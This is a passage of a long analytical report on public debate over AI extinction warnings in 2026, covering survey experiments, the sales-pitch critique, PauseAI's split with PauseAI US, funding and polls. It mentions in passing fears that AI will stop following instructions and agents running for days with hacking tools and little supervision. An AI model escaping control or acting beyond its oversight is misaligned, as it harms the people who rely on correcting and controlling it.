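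The two sides also share some remedies. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. Justen credits the result to a coalition ranging from Bannon to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. State laws can protect children from chatbots or require safety tests of the largest models, so people with either worry had a reason to defend the states' power to pass them.

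But the overlap is only partial. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defends the warnings but accepts that there may be trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

### Testing distraction on readers

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

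Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about AI's immediate problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

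The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. This table shows their effect on ratings of those harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
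|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction argument. Without the correction, about three of the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance would look significant by luck at the usual 5% threshold, even if the headlines had no effect.

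The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction and only just missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). But the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The published p-value implies a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact in that experiment, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42.

Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than extinction, whatever they had read. Hoes had no obvious wish to help people who warn about extinction, since she called their concern "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blogger who shares that concern complains about the phrase but welcomes the finding.

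An important limitation of the experiments is that the questionnaire reminded every participant of immediate harms by asking about them, whereas a distraction normally works by keeping another subject out of someone's mind. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from seeing weeks of coverage like that of September 2026.

A later message test suggests that extinction draws less attention than Lennard assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that extinction campaigns have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. The study also suggests that campaigners may persuade fewer people per hour by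 talking about extinction. It came ten months before Coxon's thread, which many more people noticed than any earlier warning.

### Lawmakers' time and the news

Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" An individual can become more worried about two things at once, but a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between them.

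The effect on lawmakers depends on whether warnings increase the total time they spend on AI:

hours on present harms = total hours on AI × (1 − share spent on extinction)

A hypothetical example shows how a warning about extinction could reduce or increase the time a legislature spends on AI's present harms without changing any voter's opinion about them. Suppose the legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, with 10 on extinction and 90 on present harms. After a famous warning, extinction's share rises from 10% to 40%. Present harms still get 90 hours if the total rises to 150, but they get 72 if it rises only to 120, and 120 if it doubles to 200.

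*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that extinction warnings had distracted policymakers and found few. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues consider normal for an international meeting. They also cite an analysis that found public interest in AI ethics steady or growing in the months after the 2023 warnings, with groups working on it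 still getting funding.

Their evidence is useful, but it consists of examples rather than a count of bills or hearings, and one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute. They also cannot show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's legislators, for example, still spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

Slightly newer evidence supports this. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates caution about the technology, describes "a big wave of state policy addressing the immediate harms", with children's online safety as her main example. Her group also worries about existential threats, so she has a reason to say the two concerns are compatible, but her claim about state policy is easy to check.

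Extinction has also plainly taken up a politician's time in some cases. In 2026 Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised it in an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. The panel could have been about surveillance instead, but Sanders also campaigns about AI and jobs, so one panel doesn't show that he neglected that issue. A better test would count hearings, bills and enforcement actions by subject in the year before and the year after September 2026.

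The news probably has room for fewer topics than a legislature does. Cydney Hayes writes a column on the weekend's online conversations and usually has several to choose from. In Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026), she reports that on the weekend after Coxon's thread she found almost nothing except AI doom and a selfie of the convicted fraudster Elizabeth Holmes. One person's feed is weak evidence, but this is what we would expect to see if AI doom were crowding out other topics.

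On the other hand, the thread gave critics a reason to write about present harms, and Tenbarge, Marcus and Lennard all did so within a week of Coxon's post. Their readers may have come for the extinction story, but they also read about data centres, pollution and fake nudes. The critics could answer that they had to spend half of each article on extinction.

### The sales-pitch argument

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the advertising argument. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons as follows:

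1. AI is enormously expensive to develop, and its business model is still speculative.
2. The investment pays off only if people believe the technology is powerful enough to use everywhere.
3. Nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction.
4. The warnings therefore help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

Coxon wrote that the fear inside the AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio jokes that AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". He doesn't accuse Coxon of lying, but thinks a warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still work as an advertisement.

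Others go further and describe the warnings as a strategy. Tenbarge calls apocalyptic statements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Duran asks whether the whole story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

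Gebru's version is about government rather than customers. She says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Frightened officials seek advice from people who seem to understand the danger, many of whom work for AI companies.

Serazio's argument is weakest where it moves from "powerful" to "worth buying". People who worry about extinction mostly fear that AI will stop following instructions, which a customer would normally consider a serious defect. Extinction warnings make more sense as a pitch to investors. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of vast profits might still buy the shares, because their investments will matter only if people survive.

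### What warning cost Coxon

If the warnings were a sales pitch, the people making them would presumably profit. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic’s valuation," he said.

That is good but incomplete evidence of sincerity, because Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI and would benefit if extinction warnings raised the value of every leading AI company. But his thread accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives, and someone who wanted only to raise the price of his shares could have kept his job and received more of them.

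Some critics also understated Coxon's experience. Tenbarge wrote that he had reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most. Marcus rejects Coxon's prediction but defended him against what Marcus called lies about how long Coxon had worked there. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to describe what people in the labs believe, but not to judge all of those beliefs.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could criticise the company freely. Gebru had lost her job there three years earlier after raising issues of discrimination. People on both sides have made personal sacrifices, so these can't settle who is right about extinction. They also don't remove suspicions of self-interest about the executives and current employees who repeat the warnings and still own shares.

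### What investors, customers and regulators did

Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars went into AI after the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but say there is no evidence that the warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time.

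After Coxon's thread, investors did not obviously treat the warnings as good news. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the following days, and Hayes noted that OpenAI seemed to be delaying its stock market listing. Share prices can fall for many reasons, so this is only mild evidence against the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch. A month after the thread, Serazio wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering trillion-dollar listings. That supports Seymour's remark that the warnings haven't hurt business, but it doesn't show that they helped, because we don't know how investors would have valued the companies if their staff had kept quiet.

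Companies also don't seem to think talk of extinction appeals to customers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the ones he describes, AI helps with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. He could reply that the commercials make AI seem friendly while the warnings make it seem powerful, but then almost any advertisement would fit his theory.

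A company can also sound powerful without frightening anyone. Gebru told the AI Now Institute about small groups that build language tools for communities in Africa and elsewhere. When Meta announced a single model that could translate 200 languages, she said, some potential investors told these groups to close. This is good evidence that exaggerated claims of power affect investment, which supports half of the sales-pitch argument, but Meta's claim was an ordinary boast that didn't mention extinction.

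In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. If warnings were good for business, the company would have had reason to encourage them. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is imperfect, because calling AI dangerous can make it sound more capable, while calling cigarettes dangerous doesn't make them sound better. The AI industry's election fund, Leading the Future, is better evidence that warnings don't help business, since the messages it pays for are about beating China rather than extinction.

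Some people who heard the warnings didn't believe them but still became more hostile to the companies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport doubts that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent, but he is appalled that Anthropic's staff believed they might kill everyone and carried on. He wants companies to stop racing to strengthen AI agents that, as he describes them, have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He also endorses Marcus's call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggests that Congress should act next. The warnings therefore work poorly as a sales pitch, at least on people like Newport.

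The evidence on regulators is more favourable to the critics. On the Saturday after Coxon's thread, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and asking the government to waive antitrust law so that AI companies could coordinate. Hayes called the result a "legal cartel". By the end of the month, President Trump was meeting AI executives at the White House. Swoboda and colleagues would say that such executives have access because they are rich and powerful, whether or not anyone mentions extinction. That may be true, but the warnings gave Amodei a reason to ask for a waiver that could also be worth a lot of money.

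The critics' charge of regulatory capture fits some demands much better than others. A ban on superintelligence, or the pause that most protest groups want, would stop the leading companies from pursuing their main goal. An antitrust waiver would let them agree to slow down, but if Congress wrote it too broadly, it could also let them agree on prices. Asking for a waiver isn't proof of bad faith, because without one, competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. Congress could limit the waiver to safety agreements, make the companies publish them, and keep the ban on price-fixing.

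## Who speaks for the movement

The people who want AI development paused have no common leader who can speak for them the way Dario Amodei speaks for Anthropic when he asks the US government for an antitrust waiver. Some of their groups have leaders, and Stop AI elected one, but no leader can commit the other groups to anything. Reporters and politicians still need someone to call, so a few people end up speaking for the movement even though it didn't choose them.

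### Leaders nobody chose

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the American feminist Jo Freeman described how women's liberation groups that distrusted leaders ended up with spokespeople they hadn't chosen. The groups refused to appoint anyone to speak for them, so journalists who wanted to know the movement's position asked women who were already in the public eye. Freeman called these women "stars". They usually said that they represented only themselves, but the public took them for leaders. Other members resented them, and the movement couldn't remove them because it had never appointed them. A star who left because of the criticism then had even less reason to care what the movement thought.

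The sociologist Todd Gitlin was once president of Students for a Democratic Society, a student group that became central to the American protests of the 1960s. In *The Whole World Is Watching* (1980), he argued that news coverage established some activists as leaders and made them celebrities. Reporters preferred colourful people who matched their idea of a radical. For activists who depended on coverage, keeping reporters interested mattered more than persuading members, and this rewarded increasingly dramatic statements.

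Social media can make activists prominent without press coverage. Zeynep Tufekci, who studies protests organised online, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that people with large followings become spokespeople without anyone agreeing to it. Rivals then attack them publicly on the same platforms. Tufekci also found that movements that grow quickly online often have no way to make decisions together, so they struggle to negotiate or change tactics.

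Jacob Coxon became a star in Freeman's sense within days. He led no group, but Irreplaceable soon quoted him on its page for the October walkout. Gitlin's argument fits Stop AI better, because serving Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage got the group far more coverage than its press conference before the trial.

PauseAI has tried to avoid the problem by deciding in advance who speaks for it. According to da Rui and Fournes, its local groups pass regional media requests to a national team, which passes important ones to a communications director. National chapters sign a charter and use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. In Germany, politicians have one lobbyist to contact. A small executive team has replaced a leadership group of about 20 people, whose attendance varied from meeting to meeting.

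This answers Freeman's complaint about structure, but the leaders are still unelected. Senior volunteers and chapter heads can advise through a council, while the chief executive reports to a board. The arrangement also didn't cover the best-known person using the PauseAI name in the United States, who did not work for PauseAI.

### PauseAI withdraws its endorsement

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, emailed supporters to announce that the organization "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", meaning mainly PauseAI US's founder, Holly Elmore. Fournes added that PauseAI hoped to keep working with supporters in the United States.

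PauseAI could disown Elmore but couldn't dismiss her, because PauseAI US is an American charity with its own donors and three employees. It was budgeting about $440,000 for a year's work. In June, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023, so the organisation it was disowning probably had more money each year than it did.

In November 2025, PauseAI's website still listed Elmore in its own leadership team and described PauseAI US as part of its network. By February 2026, after Fournes had taken over, PauseAI listed Elmore with the heads of national chapters instead. In June, da Rui and Fournes called PauseAI US "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". One reader replied that no disclaimer would work, because as long as the names were so similar, people would credit or blame each organisation for what the other did.

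Elmore had made the same complaint about Stop AI. After an online forum user blamed PauseAI for a heckling incident and then learned that Stop AI was responsible, Elmore wrote that Stop AI's founders had been "basically stealing our name".

In its email, PauseAI gave two main reasons for the break. First, it criticises harmful actions but on principle condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to non-violence. The second reason was strategic. PauseAI believed that people who work on AI safety were beginning to support a pause, and it wanted to make changing sides easy for them. It argued that it could not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". This was consistent with *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, in which PauseAI promises to be respectful and to act in good faith.

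The attacks were mostly posts by Elmore on X. She has written that it is wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in "disempowering or destroying humanity". She has also tied these posts to her organisation, writing that "my tweets do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince".

Some of Elmore's targets also want AI development slowed or stopped. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Dave Kasten, another AI safety advocate, wrote that she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees attended, and compared him to a supporter of slavery. He said he had asked both organisations several times to oppose such attacks, but both refused. He also named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Amanda Askell of Anthropic as targets, and said that even Eliezer Yudkowsky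 had objected to the posts about Askell.

At least one of these quarrels began with a post that people read differently. Kasten says the remark that Elmore condemned was a joke. Elmore took it as a sincere endorsement of AI companies, and someone who looked at it later thought it read that way too.

Alvaro Cuba, PauseAI US's development director, had given much of the group's answer in that discussion, about two months before the break. He wrote that people who join AI companies otherwise hear "unadulterated praise" on X, so it is valuable to tell them the work is wrong. He said this applied to sales and design staff as well as researchers, since all of them could find jobs elsewhere. He also said the group's main priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet their congressional representatives' staff, not Elmore's posts.

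In one critic's summary of her case for confrontation, Elmore argues that the situation is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry exchange can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. PauseAI US could check the last claim against its own records. But a method that helps one organisation recruit might still make a pause less likely if it drives away more supporters from the wider movement than it attracts.

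Anecdotal evidence supports both sides. After reading Kasten's complaint, a prospective donor looked through Elmore's posts, liked many of them and decided she was probably good to have around. A supporter in Britain had hesitated to join PauseAI's chapter there, assuming that PauseAI endorsed her approach. Yudkowsky took PauseAI's side, writing that in its place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name, though he did not endorse every reason in its email.

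PauseAI did not change its name. The break immediately left it without an endorsed national organisation in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. The timing was also bad for newcomers, because Coxon posted his thread within about a week, and anyone in the United States who then searched for PauseAI could find two organisations, one of which had just disowned the other's leader. Fournes soon published an appeal, headed "Crunch Time is Now", in which he told supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians. For the United States, he suggested the message that President Trump should negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping.

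### Whether to judge people or their actions

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, has told Elmore that she sometimes condemns people without enough argument. But he also defends many of her judgements as reasoned. He argues that if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone soon, helping to build it is very wrong, and people are entitled to think badly of anyone who does.

One reply is that the conclusion depends on what the person knows. A researcher who sincerely believes that Anthropic makes the world safer may be mistaken without being wicked. Elmore's defenders answer that many researchers have deceived themselves because their salaries and friendships depend on it, and that self-deception about something this serious is a moral failing. This could be true of some researchers, but outsiders would struggle to test it, and it lets a critic treat every sincere disagreement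 as further proof of guilt.

PauseAI's principle has problems too. Calling someone reckless is not violence in the ordinary sense, and people learn about character mainly from actions. The movement also has to judge character because it demands, among other things, that company bosses promise to pause. Whether Demis Hassabis or Sam Altman would keep that promise depends partly on how trustworthy they are.

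A commenter suggested that organisations should state facts anyone can check, such as that Anthropic made a commitment and later changed it, and leave individuals to say whom they distrust and why. This seems better than either organisation's rule, because PauseAI can verify a broken commitment but can't know that thousands of volunteers share one opinion of Altman's motives. Elmore presented her posts as her organisation's worldview, which removed the distinction between her own judgements and the group's.

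The hardest argument was over Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg trial" of people who work at AI companies. She imagines a near-disaster that persuades the world to stop, and asks what should happen to those responsible. They might say that no law forbade building superintelligence, but Nazi defendants made a similar argument in 1945.

Critics heard the reference to Nuremberg as a call for state violence, since the original trials applied newly defined crimes and ended in executions. A defender answered that trials are society's alternative to violence, and that existing offences such as reckless endangerment might cover the companies' conduct. Someone who wants a prosecution under existing law, where a judge could throw the case out, would do better to avoid the word "Nuremberg", because it suggests a special court for defeated enemies.

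Another objection is that, in practice, people are less likely to change sides if they expect the other side to put them on trial. The events of September partly support this. Coxon had spent three years helping to build more capable models, and the people who confirmed the thread, including Evan Hubinger, still worked at Anthropic. By Elmore's rule they were all doing wrong by working there, yet they were also the most useful witnesses the movement had ever had. Elmore could answer that Coxon quit, which is exactly what Elmore asks AI company staff to do.

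Shapira also defends Elmore by arguing that going further than anyone else makes milder criticism easier. This is a version of the radical flank effect, but the experiments on that effect did not test harsh words about individuals, and few outsiders could tell PauseAI from PauseAI US.

### What each speaker can represent

Elmore and Fournes were arguing over one organisation's name. Many other people claim to speak about the danger, and each expects to be heard for a different reason.

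| Speaker | Claim to be heard | Can speak for | Can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former AI company staff | Inside knowledge | What they saw and what colleagues believe | What the public should accept |
| Grassroots organisers | Members | What members have agreed to and will turn up for | What everyone worried about AI wants |
| Researchers | Expertise | How AI works and what might go wrong | How much risk is worth taking |
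| Workers and artists | Experience | What AI is doing to their work | Whether superintelligence can be controlled |
| Creators | An audience | Their own opinions | What their viewers believe |

Former employees are the hardest spokespeople to replace, because nobody else can describe private conversations inside the companies. A week after Coxon's thread, International Business Times' *AI Researcher Says He Left Google DeepMind Over Concern* (2026) reported another resignation, by a researcher who thought humanity "might be running out of time". But those who speak out are a self-selected group. Staff who think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign over it, so counting resignations would overstate how worried the average employee is. Some worried staff also stay quiet because of their contracts, shares or careers, so counting public warnings would miss them. Anonymous surveys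 of current staff would be a better guide than either count.

Organisers can point to their members, but people who join a group don't necessarily agree with all its positions. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join it are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI. The chapter still puts extinction first when it talks to politicians and journalists. That is defensible for a group with a published mission, but a politician who hears that the chapter's members fear extinction should probably consider that about half of them may care much more about other problems.

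Organisers can also misread a crowd. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that after the London march of February 2026, people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A participant disputed this in the comments, saying that people at each table listed their worries, one person from each table read out a list, and nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The same participant complained that a speaker from PauseAI had not mentioned extinction. One witness can't have followed every table, but the format described suggests that the meeting had no vote or other procedure for converging on a demand.

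Another commenter asked why the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes replied that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024 and could reach more people. He added that people such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a position in the middle. That distance probably makes Bengio's expertise more persuasive to a sceptical official, but it also means that PauseAI can't count every scientist who shares its fears as a supporter of its demands.

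The organisations with the strongest claims to represent other people mostly focus on issues other than AI. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. SAG-AFTRA's members elect their president and can vote for a replacement, while PauseAI's volunteers have no such vote over Fournes. But the members elect a president mainly to protect their pay and working conditions, so the union's endorsement is good evidence of what its leaders think about AI and work, and weaker evidence that actors want a ban on superintelligence. An illustrator on a march speaks from direct experience but has no mandate from other illustrators, some of whom use AI themselves.

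Creators come closest to what Tufekci describes. Hank Green's sponsored episode on extinction risk was widely watched, but his viewers had subscribed to a science programme. People who listen to a creator, even in large numbers, have not necessarily authorised that person to speak for them, especially when a sponsor has paid for the message.

### Who could call off the protests

An official who wants to make a concession needs a negotiator who can offer something in return. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's article cited the American civil rights movement as an example. Political leaders knew whom to call to learn its demands, and could expect that meeting those demands would end some protests and win the movement's support. The commenter advised PauseAI to make it equally obvious to outsiders who can state its demands.

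PauseAI's licensing and press rules help establish who speaks for PauseAI, but they don't bind other groups. If every major lab promised a conditional pause, Michael Trazzi could declare Stop the AI Race's main demand met and stop marching, but Irreplaceable would still be campaigning about jobs and residents would still be fighting data centres. A company trying to satisfy its critics would have to deal with several groups that want different things, and it might reasonably wonder what a concession to any one of them would achieve.

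Without an accepted negotiator, outsiders can also speak in the movement's name. A second commenter passed on a warning from a private group chat whose members were mostly hostile to stopping AI research. According to the warning, campaigners with little political skill gather widespread public anger, and more skilled people then take control of it. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to restrain the railroads, but the railroads arguably came to use it against competition. AI companies could likewise form a sham safety body, get an AI treaty to exempt its members' research, and use the treaty to shut down everyone else.

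da Rui accepted that this was a real danger. Her answer was that a movement built around one precise demand is harder to capture, because members can see when someone waters it down. She also relies on members' loyalty to a community that treats them well. The first answer is the better one, since loyal members may follow leaders who have themselves been persuaded to compromise.

Other commenters pointed out that the warning applies to any attempt at regulation, including quiet lobbying, and that even a captured treaty might slow the race by reducing the number of companies in it. But if the treaty exempted safety research and the largest labs could carry on as before under that label, the most dangerous work would continue even with fewer companies.

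### Closeness to AI companies and effective altruism

Before starting PauseAI US, Elmore spent about a decade in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She organised its groups at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. She says she had to leave that job and lost many friends because she pursued a pause in AI development.

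Around the end of 2025 she told effective altruists in a post on their forum that she would no longer try to persuade them. She argued that they care too much about staying on good terms with AI companies, partly because technical jobs there carry the most prestige. She also wrote that they treat a pause as all or nothing, although public pressure could help win smaller safety measures even if a full pause failed. Her most pointed complaint was that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea.

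Elmore also believes that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in that world, refused to explore a pause in 2023 because it serves Anthropic's interests, but she did not show that this was the motive. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds the donor (now called Coefficient Giving), was an early investor in Anthropic. That is a good reason for donors to disclose their interests and explain their refusals. It doesn't establish why Open Philanthropy refused, because people with no stake in Anthropic also doubted that a pause was achievable.

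Daniel Kokotajlo worries that safety advocates are too cosy with the AI companies. This could happen without bad faith, because people who share offices, friends and career plans with company staff may come to find some proposals unreasonable without noticing why. The way to test for this is to look at what a group asks for. It is hard to call a group cosy if it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, even if its members have friends at the companies. A request for only voluntary testing is harder to interpret, since the group might be cosy or might think testing is the most it can get.

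Some effective altruists agreed with Elmore that the movement had got too close to industry. One objected that 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, still advertised safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Another thought her anger would attract people who were tired of the movement's habits. But when a third told her that she was pushing away potential supporters, she accused him of threatening to withhold support. Kasten pointed out that the man had worked with one of her colleagues on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress, and asked her to consider that she was sometimes "shooting at the wrong targets".

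Supporters of a pause also disagree about whether safety work inside the companies is acceptable. One commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* wrote that alignment research and research that makes AI more capable are as different as medicine and poison, but that drinking a cup that is mostly poison is still a bad idea. The commenter said this was a personal view, not that of PauseAI's leaders.

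Elmore's description of effective altruists as uninterested in the public looks less accurate now than when she wrote it. The reluctance she described remained in November 2026, but prominent people were arguing against it. That month, Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, told readers of 80,000 Hours' newsletter that the public, taken together, could probably have a larger effect than the AI companies. Earlier in the month, Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that getting the public involved is not very dangerous. She wrote this because people around her kept saying the opposite. She reported that some of them picture the public as a "wild and crazy god" that campaigners would be unwise to wake.

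### The questions about PauseAI's money

da Rui and Fournes published their article in June 2026 partly to raise funds. They wrote that PauseAI would run out of money in October, needed $300,000 a year to survive, and could carry out its plans for growth with about $1 million. Fournes later reported a donation that would last another two months. If no more came, he said, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

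Kasten objected that the article asked for money without properly explaining PauseAI's history with PauseAI US. He argued that donors could not evaluate either group without knowing how closely the two had worked together at the start. Da Rui answered that she had joined the staff only recently and would leave the subject to Fournes, who was on leave. Kasten's request was fair. PauseAI would soon repudiate the leader of PauseAI US, and if its own leaders already expected that in June, donors would have wanted to know.

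The need for money may also help explain the break. One participant in the discussion of the email claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another important donor to AI safety work, had refused to support PauseAI because the fund would not pay for advocacy or anything that could be taken as encouraging violence. The commenter thought the refusal had made PauseAI's leaders so anxious that they now described harsh criticism as a kind of violence. This claim is second-hand, and PauseAI had its own reasons to dislike Elmore's posts. But PauseAI was four months from running out of money and could hardly ignore that some donors disliked the posts too.

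The break could also bring PauseAI US donations. The prospective donor who liked Elmore's posts expected Anthropic's employees to start giving large sums to AI safety groups, and was looking for a group they would not fund. Elmore's view of those employees made PauseAI US an obvious candidate.

In late November, Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups might be the most underfunded part of AI safety, and that a shortage of money makes them too cautious to act. Vael Gates has a stake in this, having founded and, until August, led Humans in Control, a group that wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 US election. But the chapters' finances support the argument. PauseAI's British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, and according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, its funding from the global organisation was due to stop at the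 end of June.

Dependence on a few donors affects who can speak as well as how much a group can do. PauseAI has to consider what its largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, will tolerate. PauseAI France has gone furthest towards reducing this dependence. It has more than 100 paying members and its own staff, and da Rui and Fournes call it the first chapter to support itself. Its members can't vote Fournes out, but they can stop paying if they dislike what the chapter says in their name.

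## What the attention has changed

Jacob Coxon's opening post had 169 million views within five days, while the largest London march in the following months drew about 1,000 people. For a warning to change anything, someone who sees it has to believe it, care about it more than most other problems, and then do something that a politician or a company notices. Most people drop out at one of these steps. Polls and crowd counts give a rough idea of where, but it is much harder to tell whether the people who remained changed anything.

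### What people see

Before September 2026, few of the AI videos that people watched were about extinction. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* covers about 25,000 videos posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total.

The researchers searched for keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI and used software to transcribe the videos. Language models then processed the transcripts in several passes, which filtered out irrelevant videos, classified each remaining one as embracing or resisting AI, applied a stricter check to that classification, and assigned a topic from a fixed list. The researchers set the models' confidence threshold using samples they had checked by hand. They also weighted each topic by views, so one video with a million views counted as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

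Content that embraces AI beat content that resists it by about three to one. These were the main topics on each side:

| Embraces AI | Share | Resists AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Learning | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
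| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

If the three-to-one ratio holds for views as well as videos, existential risk got 8% of a quarter of the views, or 2%, which is at most 40 million of the 2 billion. Memes and effects got about 32%, or 16 times as much. Coxon's opening post alone got four times as many views as the 40 million for existential risk, although X can count a view when someone only scrolls past. Many of the most popular extinction videos showed famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, or summarised what they had said.

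The three-to-one ratio is a poor measure of approval. Someone who laughs at an AI-generated panda hasn't necessarily formed an opinion of AI, and without the memes and effects the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1 (3 × 0.57). One reader pointed out that the models classified what creators said, not how audiences reacted, so a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" still counts as embracing AI.

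With a longer list of positive keywords, the study would also have found a larger number of positive videos. It was online by July, so it can't show what people saw after Coxon's thread. The sociologist Tina Law at UC Davis is analysing viewers' comments on more than 50,000 YouTube videos, which should give better evidence of approval, but her collection stops in 2025.

### What people believe

A week after the thread, 63% of Americans in a poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called that outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings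 were marketing. The public therefore seems less suspicious of the warnings than the critics who call them a sales pitch.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Much of the concern may therefore be about misuse rather than the loss of control that Coxon's thread described.

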